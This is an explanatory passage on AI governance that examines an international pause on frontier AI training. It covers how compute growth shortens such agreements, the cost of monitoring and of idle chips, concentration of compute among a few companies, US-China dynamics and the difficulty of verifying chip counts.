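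Growth in compute can also undermine a pause that doesn't limit chip production. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work after two years would need only 5.7 months. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefits of the agreement after about 19 months. The agreement could last 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would not be worth starting if it cost twice as much.

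These dates assume, among other things, that compute grows fourfold a year. Slower growth would give the agreement more time, which is a reason to limit new chips as well as training. Plan A, an earlier proposal by AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, far longer than Gan's example allows. AI Futures Project also worries that unused compute would accumulate and could drive very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed, so Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

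### Cost, power and cheating

During a pause in AI training, each gigawatt of idle capacity would cost its owner about $10 billion a year. Letting companies keep serving customers would avoid most of that loss, but it requires a way to verify that nobody is training. AI Futures Project says that if countries agreed to a pause without having prepared for it, they might have to switch off most of their GPUs.

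Limits on compute also favour whoever already has it. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and a cap on new chips would make their share more valuable and harder to challenge. Marciniak warns that companies that control this infrastructure can influence who enters the market and on what terms. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asks whether AI companies should regulate themselves at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of the employees' letter also raised regulatory capture, and asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

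AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk in principle, but concedes that a government could use risk assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. A rule that sets the same compute shares for every company is harder to misuse and easier to check.

A country that slows down alone also risks its lead. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan's estimate of 12 months comes from the same source, so it doesn't confirm this one. Neither government had embraced a slowdown by September 2026. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China. IFP recommends that the two countries use their AI dialogue to prepare verification methods, which would be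 useful even if they agreed on a limit only later.

Those methods would have to be very accurate. A country that hid 1% of the world's chips at the end of 2026, or about 500,000 H100e, could do 5.5e27 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation, 11 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Even the best-documented count, of Nvidia's Hopper chips, is uncertain by up to a quarter.
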